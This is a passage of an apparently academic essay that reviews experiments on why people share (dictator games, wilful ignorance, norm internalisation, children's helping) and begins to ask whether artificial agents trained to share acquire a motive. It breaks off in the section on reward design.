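In the usual dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, also let some dictators take money from the other player. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the first version, the dictator could give the other player up to $5. In the second, she could also take $1 from him, and in the third, up to $5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. The dictators were students at the University of Maryland, and each played only one version.

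| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If a dictator would rather give $2 than nothing, the option of taking a dollar from the other player instead gives her no obvious reason to change her mind. She cares enough about him to give up $2, and he wants the money as much as before. A dictator who believes in equal shares should also give $2.50 in each of the first three versions, whether her rule is to split the extra $5 or to leave both players with the same total.

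List suggests that people infer from their options which social norm applies. If an experimenter has just handed a dictator money and asked only whether she would like to share it, giving nothing looks entirely selfish, but it looks like restraint if she could also have taken the other player's money. List admits that this is speculative and that his experiment can't identify the mechanism. The dictators might instead have interpreted the option to take as a hint that all the money was theirs to claim.

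Even in the third version, some dictators took less than they could have, so his results do not suggest that people are simply greedy. When both players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of the 47 took. Many people apparently accept a rule against taking what somebody has worked for. Someone who cared about the other player might also leave his money alone if she thought he would mind losing earned money more than unearned money, but few of these dictators cared enough to give him any of theirs.

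Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that people's generosity could turn into taking when he let them take a partner's money. He considers two explanations: people may judge an option by comparing it with the alternatives, or their generosity may be an artefact of the experiment, because they guess what the researcher wants and do it. He thinks his data favour the second. On either explanation, we can't infer a person's θ, the weight she puts on her own wants, from one dictator game and expect it to predict what she will do in the next.

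### Paying to leave quietly

A dictator may share because she doesn't want the other player to think badly of her. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested this in *What you don't know won't hurt me*. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. Before telling the other student about the game, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to drop it. If she accepted, the other student would get nothing and would never know there had been money to share.

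This is a bad offer for anyone who cares only about who gets how much. A selfish dictator can keep all $10 by staying in the game, and one who cares about the other student can stay, keep $9 and give him $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators took the $9, and nine of those 11 had just decided to give something.

In the second study, 21 dictators faced the same choice, and nine left. Another 24 played a private version in which the other student would never learn about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any money he received would come with a note thanking him for his time and describing it as an additional payment. Only one of these 24 left. This makes it unlikely that people left the ordinary game just because the experimenters had offered them the option, or to avoid a difficult decision, since both reasons applied equally to the private version.

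Dana and colleagues adapt a simple formula to describe a dictator who wants to do what the other person expects:

U = X − m − a|μ − m|

Here X is the sum she has to divide, m is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks he expects, and a is how much it bothers her to give more or less than that. Suppose she has $10 and thinks he expects $5. If a is 2, she scores 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 by giving nothing and 5 by giving $5, so she gives half. But if she leaves with $9, he expects nothing, and she scores 9. If a is 0.5, she would give nothing in the game and score 7.5, which is still less than 9. Anyone with an a above 0.2 does better by leaving, including many people who would never have shared.

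Someone who cares about the other student shouldn't take the $9, and neither should someone who shares on principle. The other student wants money whether or not he knows about the game, and a duty to share equally still applies when nobody will find out. The dictators who gave and then left resemble the women in Batson's experiments who flipped a coin and ignored the result. These dictators were willing to give money to look fair, but they preferred to leave when that let them avoid looking unfair for less money.

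However, the formula can't explain everyone's giving. In the private version the other student expects nothing, so a dictator who cares only about what the other student expects should give nothing. Thirteen of the 24 still gave, and the average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary version. With so few people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Dana and colleagues accept that some of their dictators cared about the other student's welfare.

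Across both studies, 61 dictators played the ordinary version. Twenty-six (43%) decided to give and did so, 17 (28%) decided to give and then left, and 18 (30%) never meant to give anything. Someone who saw only the first decision would have counted the first two groups as generous.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid sharing by not finding out whether anyone needs them to. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid each player $5. When dictators knew both players' payoffs, 74% chose B.

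In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but didn't know what the other player would get. His payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with A paying him $5 and B paying him $1. She could find out for nothing by clicking a button. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the dictators chose without looking. When A was in fact worse for the other player, only 37% of dictators chose B.

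Anyone who would choose B in the first version has a reason to click, because she is willing to give up $1 so that the other person can have $4 more. If she clicks to look, she can choose B when it helps him and A when A is better for both of them. If she chooses A without looking, there is a 50% chance that he gets $4 less than he would have under B. So if people's choices came only from settled views about how much each person should get, about 74% would have looked and then chosen B whenever it helped the other person.

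Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out the explanation that dictators were just too lazy or impatient to click. They made each dictator open one of two folders, which took the same time and effort, but only one folder revealed the other player's payments. The experimenters could not tell what any individual had chosen. When the payments were known, 78% of dictators chose the equal payment. When dictators could avoid knowing, 53% did, and only 22% of those for whom B was the kind choice chose it. Only half of the 54 participants were dictators, so the percentages are rough, but the difference was statistically significant.

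Later research has found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice (2023)*, a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. The researchers' Scientific American article, *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, gives the rates of altruistic choice as 55% when people knew the consequences and 39% when they had to ask. It also reports that people who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who were simply told.

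About 60 in every 100 people looked, and about 62% of those, or 37 people, then chose altruistically. When people had no way to avoid the facts, 55 in every 100 did. The difference suggests that roughly 18 of the 40 who didn't look, or nearly half, would probably have chosen altruistically if they had known the facts. This assumes that people who looked behaved as they would have if someone had told them.

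In Scientific American, the researchers say they can't rule out that some participants stayed ignorant only because they failed to click. Grossman and Hua agree that inattention may explain a sizeable portion of the ignorance. Across 14 studies, they count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) who stayed ignorant, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. The rate depends heavily on details such as whether people must act to get the information or to avoid it.

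People become more willing to find out how their choices affect others when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, which inattention doesn't explain. Grossman and Hua report that in such cases, participants who are uninformed by default readily choose to find out. Some people have also stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. These people seem to have a rule like "don't harm others for a small gain" that affects them only when they can see it applies. Batson similarly argued that people can easily persuade themselves that a principle doesn't cover the present case.

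### Measuring the rule itself

Researchers can easily say after an experiment that participants were following a norm. To test this claim, they have to find out what the norm is without looking at how the same people shared.

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber described a dictator game to people and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each possible choice would be. Raters earned money if their answer matched the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would approve of rather than their own opinions. Other participants then played the game.

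Krupka and Weber compared the standard game, in which the dictator starts with all $10, with one in which each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take. The dictator can reach the same final amounts in both games. Raters thought it worse to end up with everything by taking the other player's $5 than by failing to share. Dictators were also less likely to leave the other player with nothing when that meant taking his money.

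Krupka and Weber model this by adding a term for norms to the value of the money:

u = V(money) + γN(act)

N is how appropriate the group thinks the act is, and γ is how much the dictator cares about acting appropriately. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce List's result. Suppose V is the number of dollars she keeps, N runs from −1 to 1, and γ is 4. If an even split of $10 has a rating of 1 and keeping everything has a rating of −0.8, sharing scores 5 + (4 × 1) = 9 and keeping everything scores 10 − (4 × 0.8) = 6.8, so she shares. Now suppose she can also take a dollar, and this makes giving nothing neutral, with a rating of 0. Keeping the $10 then scores 10, sharing still scores 9, and taking the extra dollar, with a rating of −1, scores 11 − 4 = 7. She therefore neither gives nor takes, though she cares about the norm as much as before.

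The other player wants money equally in both games, so this result favours rule-following over care as an explanation of why sharing varies between them. But γ could represent a wish to do right or a fear of disapproval. The result also doesn't show whether a dictator who gives the same amount in every version is following a norm or cares about the other player.

In *Do the Right Thing* (2018), Valerio Capraro and David Rand asked participants to choose between an equal division of money and a less equal one with a larger total. They varied only the wording, so that the labels presented the equal division as the morally right choice to some participants and the larger total as the morally right choice to others. The same people also played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma.

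Capraro and Rand found that people who chose the option labelled as moral were more generous in the other game, whether that option was the equal division or the larger total. If sharing came from a liking for equality, people who chose the equal division should have shared more regardless of the labels, and if it came from a desire for people to have as much as possible, those who chose the larger total should have. Capraro and Rand conclude that sharing in these games comes from a general preference for doing what one thinks is right.

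Capraro and Rand's result fits the principled sharer better than the carer or someone who just likes equal amounts. It fits especially well with the person Johnson King describes, who wants to do the right thing whatever that turns out to be. But the experiment doesn't separate a concern for rightness from a concern for appearances, because a person who wants to look good would also choose the option with the moral label and then share.

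### Obeying a pointless rule

Most rules about sharing help somebody, so people might follow them because they care about whoever benefits. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov avoided this problem in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016) by using a rule that helped nobody. Each participant guided a figure across a computer screen past a series of traffic lights. The instructions said the rule was to wait at each red light until it turned green. Participants lost money for every second they took, and there was no penalty for walking through a red light.

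Participants who waited longer at the lights gave more in a dictator game. They can't have waited for the sake of other people, since nobody gained from it. The simplest explanation is that people differ in how much they respect rules in general, and that this respect is part of what makes them share.

The correlation between rule-following and sharing doesn't show that people share only because they respect rules, since someone can respect rules and care about people too. It may also reflect obedience to the experimenter, who stated the rule about the lights and set up the dictator game. If so, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov have identified people who do what is expected of them in a laboratory, which is close to Bardsley's explanation of dictator giving.

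In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo distinguish four reasons people might obey a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as punishment, beliefs about what others do and approve of, and concern for those whom the rule affects. They ran four sets of online experiments, with 14,034 participants, in which they could add or remove each reason separately. In the basic version, participants were anonymous, nobody punished them, and breaking the rule harmed no one. Between 55% and 70% still obeyed it, at a cost to themselves.

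Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and beliefs about other people are both fundamental to why people obey rules. This fits Kitcher's suggestion that people follow rules from a mixture of motives. A participant can lose money by obeying a pointless rule without approving of it, whereas someone who shares on principle approves of the rule they follow.

### When care and fairness conflict

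The strongest evidence that care and fairness are different motives comes from cases in which they require different actions. Batson and colleagues set up two such cases in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995). In the first, participants assigned other people to pleasant and unpleasant tasks. Unlike the women in the coin-flip studies, they had nothing to gain. The instructions mentioned that most people thought a coin flip was the fairest way to decide. Participants who had been led to feel empathy for one of the workers were more likely to skip the coin and give that worker the pleasant task. Those who did so agreed that favouring someone was less fair and less moral than flipping a coin.

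In the second experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how she felt and others to listen objectively. All the participants could then move her to the top of the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. Seventy-three per cent of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively.

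Neither a principle of fairness nor a wish to look fair can explain why empathy made people act unfairly, especially when they knew they were doing so. The results fit the carer well, though they don't prove that participants wanted to help Sheri for her own sake. They may instead have wanted to relieve the distress her story caused them. The results also show a weakness of care as a guide to conduct, because the other children on the list had parents and feelings too, but participants hadn't heard from them.

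In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity* (2012), Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson found that children sometimes put fairness first. They told children about two boys who had cleaned their room and needed a reward. The children divided some erasers between the boys until one was left over, then decided whether to give it to one of the boys or throw it away. Six- to eight-year-olds mostly threw it away.

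Throwing the last eraser away makes sense if the children were trying to keep the boys' shares equal. If they had only wanted the boys to have more of what they liked, they would have given it to either of them, since one would have gained and the other would have lost nothing. But the children weren't just matching numbers, because they were willing to give the extra eraser to a boy who had done more of the work. They might still have acted partly out of care, if they thought the boy who missed out would be upset.

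The two studies involve people of different ages in very different situations, so we can't use them to judge which motive is generally stronger. But together they suggest that care and fairness are different motives, since the adults did something they considered unfair to benefit a person they felt for, while the children wasted something a boy would have liked in order to be fair.

### Could it be confusion?

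All the explanations so far assume that participants understood what they were doing. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West question this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016).

In a public-goods game, players can keep their money or put it into a common pot. Suppose there are four players, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. For each dollar you put in, the group gets two dollars, but you get back only fifty cents. You make the most money by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, though everyone does better if all four contribute than if none does. Many people contribute more when others contribute more. Economists call these people conditional cooperators and often conclude that they care about fairness.

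Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play with computers as well as with other people. Nobody benefited from what players gave to a computer's group, so neither care nor fairness gave them a reason to contribute. Yet the players divided into the same types as before, including conditional cooperators, and tended to behave similarly in both games. Those who misunderstood how to make the most money contributed more, and some of them had passed the standard questions that researchers use to check understanding of the rules.

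One reply is that confusion accounts for only part of the cooperation. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion. He estimated that about half of the cooperation came from people who understood that they could gain by contributing nothing and contributed anyway. Burton-Chellew and colleagues' results suggest that this estimate may be too high, but they don't suggest that the true share is zero.

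Another reply is that a person may contribute when grouped with a computer even though she understands how the money works. A lifetime of dealing with people may have given her a habit of matching what others put in, which she applies to the computer without thinking. She would then resemble the trained agent. This reply explains her contribution without assuming that she misunderstood, but it doesn't restore the claim that she was being fair to anyone. It also doesn't fit well with the finding that people who misunderstood how to make money contributed more, unless the questions about money misled cooperative people into thinking about what was best for the group.

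Confusion is a much weaker explanation for sharing in dictator games, because anyone can see without calculating that keeping $10 pays more than keeping $5. It also can't easily explain why dictators paid to leave the ordinary game but hardly ever left the private one.

### How mixed are people's motives?

The studies measure how much apparent generosity disappears when researchers remove a particular condition that supports it. Among dictators who had decided to give, 17 of 43 (40%) withdrew their gift when they could do so quietly. In the meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, altruistic choices fell from 55% to 39%, a drop of a little over a quarter, when people could avoid the facts. In List's study, the share of people who gave fell by half when they could take a dollar, and by much more when they could take five. No experiment has divided adults into fixed proportions of carers, principled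 sharers and people who want to look good.

These fractions change with the experiment, so they can't be proportions of motives. One person may share partly because she feels for the other player, partly because she thinks it fair and partly because he will know what she did. Removing the last reason may or may not change her decision. People who still give don't necessarily do so because they care about the recipient. The 13 dictators who gave money to students who would never know where it came from might have cared about those students, believed in sharing, or wanted to think well of themselves.

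Many adults probably share in the laboratory mainly because they feel they are expected to, while a smaller but substantial number would probably share without that pressure. There is strong evidence that people follow some kind of rule, since their sharing varies with labels and options that make no difference to what the other player wants. The evidence that people share because they care about the other person is strongest in experiments that gave them a particular person to feel for, which the anonymous dictator game is designed to prevent.

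Anonymous gifts of cash are rare outside the laboratory, as List points out. A blog post, *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, describes a field experiment in which people could give some of their gambling chips to a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. None of the 60 people who didn't know they were in an experiment gave him any. The post warns against making too much of one study in one population, and these people may not have seen the chips as something to share. If so, they were like the principled sharer on the park bench, who keeps her pizza because nothing reminds her of her rule.

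People also help strangers in ordinary life when the situation makes it clear that they should, as in List's example of an old lady crossing the street. So how many people share in a dictator game is a poor guide to how often the same people will be generous elsewhere. To predict that, we would need to know what they think the situation requires of them and whether it involves anyone they care about.

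## Can training in a rule produce a motive?

The person who shares equally on principle had to learn that rule, probably before she could understand the reasons for it, and at first she may have obeyed it only to please her parents. She now shares because she thinks it is right. If training produced that motive in her, it might also produce it in the trained agent, which so far has acquired only the behaviour.

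### Aristotle on becoming just

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* holds that people become just by doing just acts, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. They need the right nature to begin with, since nobody could train a stone to move upwards by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Practice also changes feelings. People who face danger become cowardly or brave by getting used to feeling fear or confidence.

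Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, when it seems that they must already be just to do them, as anyone who writes a grammatical sentence must already know grammar. He answers that a boy can write a correct sentence by luck, or because his teacher told him what to write. He becomes a grammarian only when he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar.

Acting justly differs from writing grammatically. A sentence is good if the words are right, whatever the writer had in mind, but Aristotle thinks a person can do a just act without doing it justly. To do it justly, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. The trained agent's five dollars are like the boy's dictated sentence. If the agent represents the rule "divide equally", it has something like a knowledge of grammar, but it still doesn't choose equal shares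 for their own sake.

To produce a motive, practice has to change what the learner wants. For Aristotle, pleasure in the act is the sign that it has. A man who turns down a third helping is temperate if he does so gladly, but not if he resents it.

It isn't obvious why practice should produce a motive. Repetition makes an act easier, but a child whose parents force her to practise the lyre every day may end up playing it well and hating it. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat suggests in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) that practice lets the learner find out for herself that an act is worth doing. A child may believe her parents when they tell her that sharing is good, but she hasn't taken it to heart until she has learned to enjoy sharing for what is good about it. For example, a girl made to give her brother half her cake may notice how pleased he is.

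If Burnyeat is right, the result of training depends on what the learner can notice. An agent that notices only the sizes of two piles of money could divide the money equally for years without discovering anything good about doing so.

### How a rule might come to be wanted

Social scientists say that someone has internalised a norm when she follows it without needing outside rewards or punishments. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, explains how people could have evolved the capacity to internalise norms. Economic models represent a person's goals as an objective function, which she acts to maximise. Gintis proposes that parents and other members of society can partly program this function. For example, someone who has internalised truthfulness tells the truth even when lying would otherwise benefit her.

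Gintis has to explain why natural selection would let other people interfere with what a person wants, since that person could apparently do better by keeping a rule only when it suited them. He replies that people don't try to maximise their number of descendants. They pursue whatever their ancestors evolved to want, and those wants go out of date when culture changes quickly. A child who can learn to want clean hands and a store of food will then do better than a child who can't, because the second child could copy the first but doesn't want to.

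People who can internalise norms can also internalise ones that disadvantage them. Suppose the capacity to internalise norms lowers a person's reproductive success by 5%, a useful norm such as hygiene raises it by 30%, and an altruistic norm lowers it by 5%. Somebody with both norms then has a relative reproductive success of 0.95 × 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.17, compared with 1 for somebody who can't internalise norms, so the altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the useful one.

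A person who internalised only the useful norm would do better still, with a score of 1.24. Gintis argues that such people needn't take over, because children also learn norms from schools, rituals and neighbours. Let s be the cost of the altruistic norm, and let γ be the fraction of children who pick it up from an altruistic community after failing to learn it from their parents. When nearly everyone is an altruist, the number of non-altruists changes each generation by a factor of

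(1 − γ)/(1 − s)

If γ is 0.3 and s is 0.05, this is about 0.74, so their numbers fall by about a quarter each generation. Altruism is stable as long as γ is greater than s, unless people too readily copy more successful neighbours.

A society could also instill harmful norms this way, but Gintis thinks competition between groups usually eliminates them. He simulated 256 groups of 100 people and gave each group a norm that could help or harm it. No group with a harmful norm survived, and the share of people with the altruistic trait rose from about 10% to more than 85%.

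Gintis argues that people can't easily tell useful norms from harmful ones, though a biologist might expect them to have evolved a way to accept only the useful ones. For example, people may believe that immorality causes disease just as dirt does, and have no easy way to separate the two lessons. But he thinks there are limits to what society can make people want. If people gain enough by breaking a norm, others will copy them.

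Later models show more clearly how an internalised norm competes with self-interest. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, use a formula that, without a term for social rank, says

u = (1 − η)π + ηvx

Here π is the person's material payoff, x is 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she doesn't, v is the value of cooperating according to the norm, and η is how far she has internalised the norm. She cares only about her payoff if η is 0 and only about following the norm if η is 1.

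Suppose v is 1 and cooperating costs someone a dollar more than it brings her. She will cooperate only if her η is above a half. If her neighbours start punishing people who don't cooperate, and she expects the punishment to cost her 80 cents, cooperating costs her only 20 cents more than refusing, so any η above one sixth is enough. If the neighbours then stop watching, someone with an η of 0.3 will stop cooperating, while someone with an η of 0.6 will carry on.

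Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson introduced this approach in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*. In their simulations, internalisation evolved much more easily in groups that encouraged people to punish free riders than in groups that only encouraged cooperation. Kido and Takezawa (2024) confirmed this in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* and found that a strong norm of cooperation could backfire. When the highest value was placed on cooperating and half as much on punishing, only about 3% of agents ended up cooperating. Perhaps the few agents who internalised the norm left fewer descendants because they made sacrifices to cooperate while the others exploited them.

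A population may be cooperative even if few of its members have internalised a norm. In the simulations reported in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), agents who internalised the norm remained a minority but raised cooperation among other types of agent. An observer who saw almost everyone cooperating and inferred their motives from this behaviour would greatly overestimate how many had acquired the motive.

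These models explain why a capacity to internalise norms might spread, but they include the motive in the formula from the start and don't explain how a particular child's obedience turns into a desire. As in the earlier formulas for sharing, the term for the norm could stand for either a desire to do what is required or a desire to avoid guilt, and Gintis mentions both.

*How we learn social norms* suggests three ways a person might store a new norm. She might make it part of her moral values, remember it as what most people do, or keep it as a default for when she has no better idea. The first could give her a motive of principle. The second gives her a reason to follow the norm only while she thinks most people do, and the third sounds much like a habit.

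### What toddlers want before much training

To find out whether training has produced a motive, we need to know what children wanted beforehand. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied this by measuring the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, since pupils widen when people become emotionally aroused. The children watched a man drop a can he was stacking or a crayon he was drawing with, and reach for it in vain. One group could pick it up for him. In the other two groups, parents held their children back, and either another adult helped the man or nobody did.

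The children's pupils were 11% wider afterwards than before when nobody had helped the man get his crayon, but only 4% wider when either the child or the other adult had helped. Children who wanted credit for helping should have stayed aroused when the other adult helped first. They seem to have wanted the man to get his crayon, regardless of who gave it to him.

But wide pupils show that a child is aroused without showing what she wants. She might have wanted to see the man complete his reach, as she might want to see a jigsaw finished. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) tested this idea with 64 children in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*. The children became more aroused when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison where no one needed help. This favours concern for the person over a liking for completed actions as the motive.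 Hepach (2017), in *Prosocial Arousal in Children*, describes other possible motives, such as a wish to join in with what adults are doing.

*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone watches or thanks them. Two-year-olds have had some training, since parents thank and praise them, but it would be surprising if this had produced their whole motive for helping. Later training may even add less altruistic motives.

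### Rewards for helping

Training a child to help by rewarding her may weaken a motive she already has. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, had 36 toddlers help an experimenter five times by picking up things she had dropped. Each time, she gave a third of them a cube they could drop into a machine to make it jingle, thanked and praised another third, and took the object from the rest without a word. All the toddlers then had nine more chances to help, with no reward or praise, and had to leave a musical toy to do so.

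The toddlers who had received cubes now helped 53% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and 89% for those who had received nothing. Psychologists call this an overjustification effect. A child at first helps for the sake of helping, but after being rewarded comes to see helping as a way to get rewards.

There were only 12 toddlers in each group, and 34 of the 36 kept helping at least sometimes. The ones who had received cubes may have been disappointed that the cubes had stopped, and their interest in helping might have returned by the next day. But *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports a similar effect on sharing that requires a child to give something up, so the effect isn't limited to picking up pens.

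This complicates Piccinini and Schulz's view that rewards strengthen a desire the learner already has. These toddlers probably already wanted to help, and the rewards seem to have weakened that desire. Perhaps it matters whether the child sees the reward as part of a bargain. The experimenter told each rewarded toddler, "For this, you get a cube", whereas a mother who smiles when her daughter shares has not offered her anything in exchange.

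Warneken and Tomasello allow that rewards might be useful for children who have little inclination to help. They tested only children who were already willing to help, so their results don't rule out that some people could acquire a motive through rewards.

### Choosing to share

Aristotle's just person chooses just acts, and some evidence suggests that choosing to share affects children more than obeying an instruction to share. In *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) introduced 72 children, mostly aged three or four, to a sad puppet called Doggie. Some children could give Doggie a sticker or keep it. Others could give him the sticker or let the experimenter put it away. The rest had to give it to him. Each child then received three more stickers and could share them with another sad puppet, Ellie.

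Children who had given up a sticker they could have kept were more likely to give Ellie most of the new stickers than children who had obeyed an instruction. Having a free choice was not enough by itself, since children whose only alternative was to let the experimenter put the sticker away did not later share significantly more than children who had no choice.

The comparison left out children who didn't give Doggie the sticker. That removed five of the 24 who could have kept it, but only one child from each of the other groups. Dropping the five least generous children from one group would make that group look more generous, so this may account for part of the difference.

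Chernyak and Kushnir ran two more experiments to rule out other explanations. In one, 24 children had to resist playing with a sticker in order to keep it for later. They shared less with Ellie than the children who had given up a sticker for Doggie, so practice in self-control doesn't explain the result. In the other, 48 children could give Doggie either a colourful toy frog or a scrap of torn paper. Those who gave up the frog later shared more stickers than those who gave up the paper. They can't have concluded from giving away a frog that they disliked stickers, and practice in giving doesn't explain the difference because both groups had given something to Doggie.

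Chernyak and Kushnir suggest that a child who makes a costly choice infers that she is the sort of person who shares. This could be the beginning of a new motive, but she may want to live up to her new idea of herself rather than to make Ellie feel better. The experiment also tested children only a few minutes later, so it doesn't show that sharing became a settled part of their character.

### Knowing the rule without wanting to follow it

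Children can know a rule for years before it has much effect on them. In *I Should but I Won't*, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) asked children aged three to eight how they ought to share stickers and gave them a chance to share. Even the youngest said that they and other children should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds actually shared equally.

The younger children might have meant to share and then given in to temptation, as Batson's women might have done when they lost the coin toss. Smith, Blake and Harris found two reasons to doubt this. Children's scores on a test of self-control did not explain why older children shared more. And in a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they don't seem to have intended to share equally.

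The researchers conclude that children give the rule more weight as they get older. In terms of the formula, three-year-olds already know x, but their η is low. If we found the rule "divide equally" inside the trained agent, we would know as little about what it wants as we learn about what a three-year-old wants from hearing the child recite the rule.

The study can't show why the weight increases. The older children have had more training, but they also understand other people better and care more about what their classmates think. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train some children and not others, then compare them at the same age.

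### Cooperation learned in long games

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand randomly assigned people to two kinds of training, though the people were adults and the training was short. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the chance of a game continuing after each round was 7 in 8 for one group and 1 in 8 for the other.

Cooperation can earn you more than defection in the long games but not in the short ones. Suppose the dollar payoffs are the ones used earlier, and your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. A long game lasts eight rounds on average, so you can expect $24 if you always cooperate and $12 if you always defect. A short game lasts 1.14 rounds on average, so you can expect $3.43 if you always cooperate and $5.14 if you always defect.

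Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers, in which generosity could not bring them any return. Participants who had played the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. This was mainly true of people who tended to rely on rules of thumb.

The training affected how people behaved in games where the reason for cooperating no longer applied. But this looks more like a habit carried over from the long games than a new concern for other people. In those games, people learned that cooperating made money, and they had no obvious reason to start caring about their partners. It also isn't clear why a new desire to help would have appeared mainly among those who relied on rules of thumb. The training may also have changed people's beliefs. Someone who has just met many cooperative people may expect the next stranger to cooperate too, and want to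 do her share.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak made a broader claim, that everyday life trains most people to cooperate without thinking. They found that people contributed more in a public-goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate because cooperating usually benefits them, and that on reflection they realise it won't in the game.

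This result has not held up well. Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 attempts to repeat one of the experiments. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. When the researchers counted only people who kept to the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But about two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and people who answer quickly may differ in other ways from those who don't. Excluding the slow ones could therefore create a difference that the time pressure did not cause.

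Reviews of the wider research also conflict. Rand's 2016 analysis of 67 studies found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition and cooperating could bring no later benefit. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) analysed 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, and no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. So it is doubtful that people generally cooperate by default. Even if they do, a quick decision could come from sympathy, principle or habit.

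### Telling a new motive from a wider habit

Psychologists who study animals have a way to distinguish habits from actions that aim at a goal. Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by giving them to the rats and making the rats ill. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before this pressed the lever less afterwards, as if they had been pressing it to get the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Apparently, long training had turned the action into a habit. (Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce the same change in people and failed.)

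A similar test could show whether training in equal division has produced a desire for equal shares. Suppose a woman has learned to hand over $5 out of $10, and the experimenter now says he will double whatever she gives. If she still gives $5, the other player gets $10 and she keeps $5. If she wants equal shares, she should give $3.33, so that each of them has about $6.67. If she gives $5, she may be acting only from habit, or she may want to be generous or to follow the rule "give half of what you have".

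Researchers could also adapt Hepach and colleagues' experiment by training some children to divide stickers equally, then letting all the children watch somebody else divide them. If training has made a child want the shares to be equal, an unequal division should bother her even when she has nothing to do with it. If she has only learned to move her own stickers, it shouldn't. This would still not show that she cares about the child who gets fewer. To test that, the researchers would have to see whether she minds as much when that child doesn't like stickers.

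Neither Chernyak and Kushnir nor Peysakhovich and Rand included a test of this kind. Preschoolers who had given a frog to one puppet shared stickers with another, but a habit of giving things to sad puppets could also explain this. The preschoolers' result looks more like the start of a motive than the other study's does, because it depended on what they had given up and not just on what they had done. We would know more if the experimenters had asked the children a month later to share with a person, in a game where handing over half the stickers would leave the shares unequal.

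## Do artificial agents trained to share have a motive for sharing?

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's rewards, repeat its training from the start, and examine or alter what happens inside it when it makes a choice, whereas nobody can list everything that taught a particular child to share. They still have to work out what the training produced, because an agent that gives away half its money may have a goal that giving serves, or may have learned only which answer earns a reward.

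Most of the recent experiments use language models, which are programs trained first to predict the next word in a large body of human writing and then to act as assistants. That writing includes many examples of people sharing and explanations of why they should. Researchers who teach such a model to cooperate therefore control only the last part of its training.

### Rewarding the act and rewarding the result

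In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. The simplest way to train it to cooperate is to give it a point whenever it cooperates. Trainers can instead build a concern for others into the reward by counting the other player's winnings as part of the agent's score, or build in a norm by taking points away when the agent breaks it.

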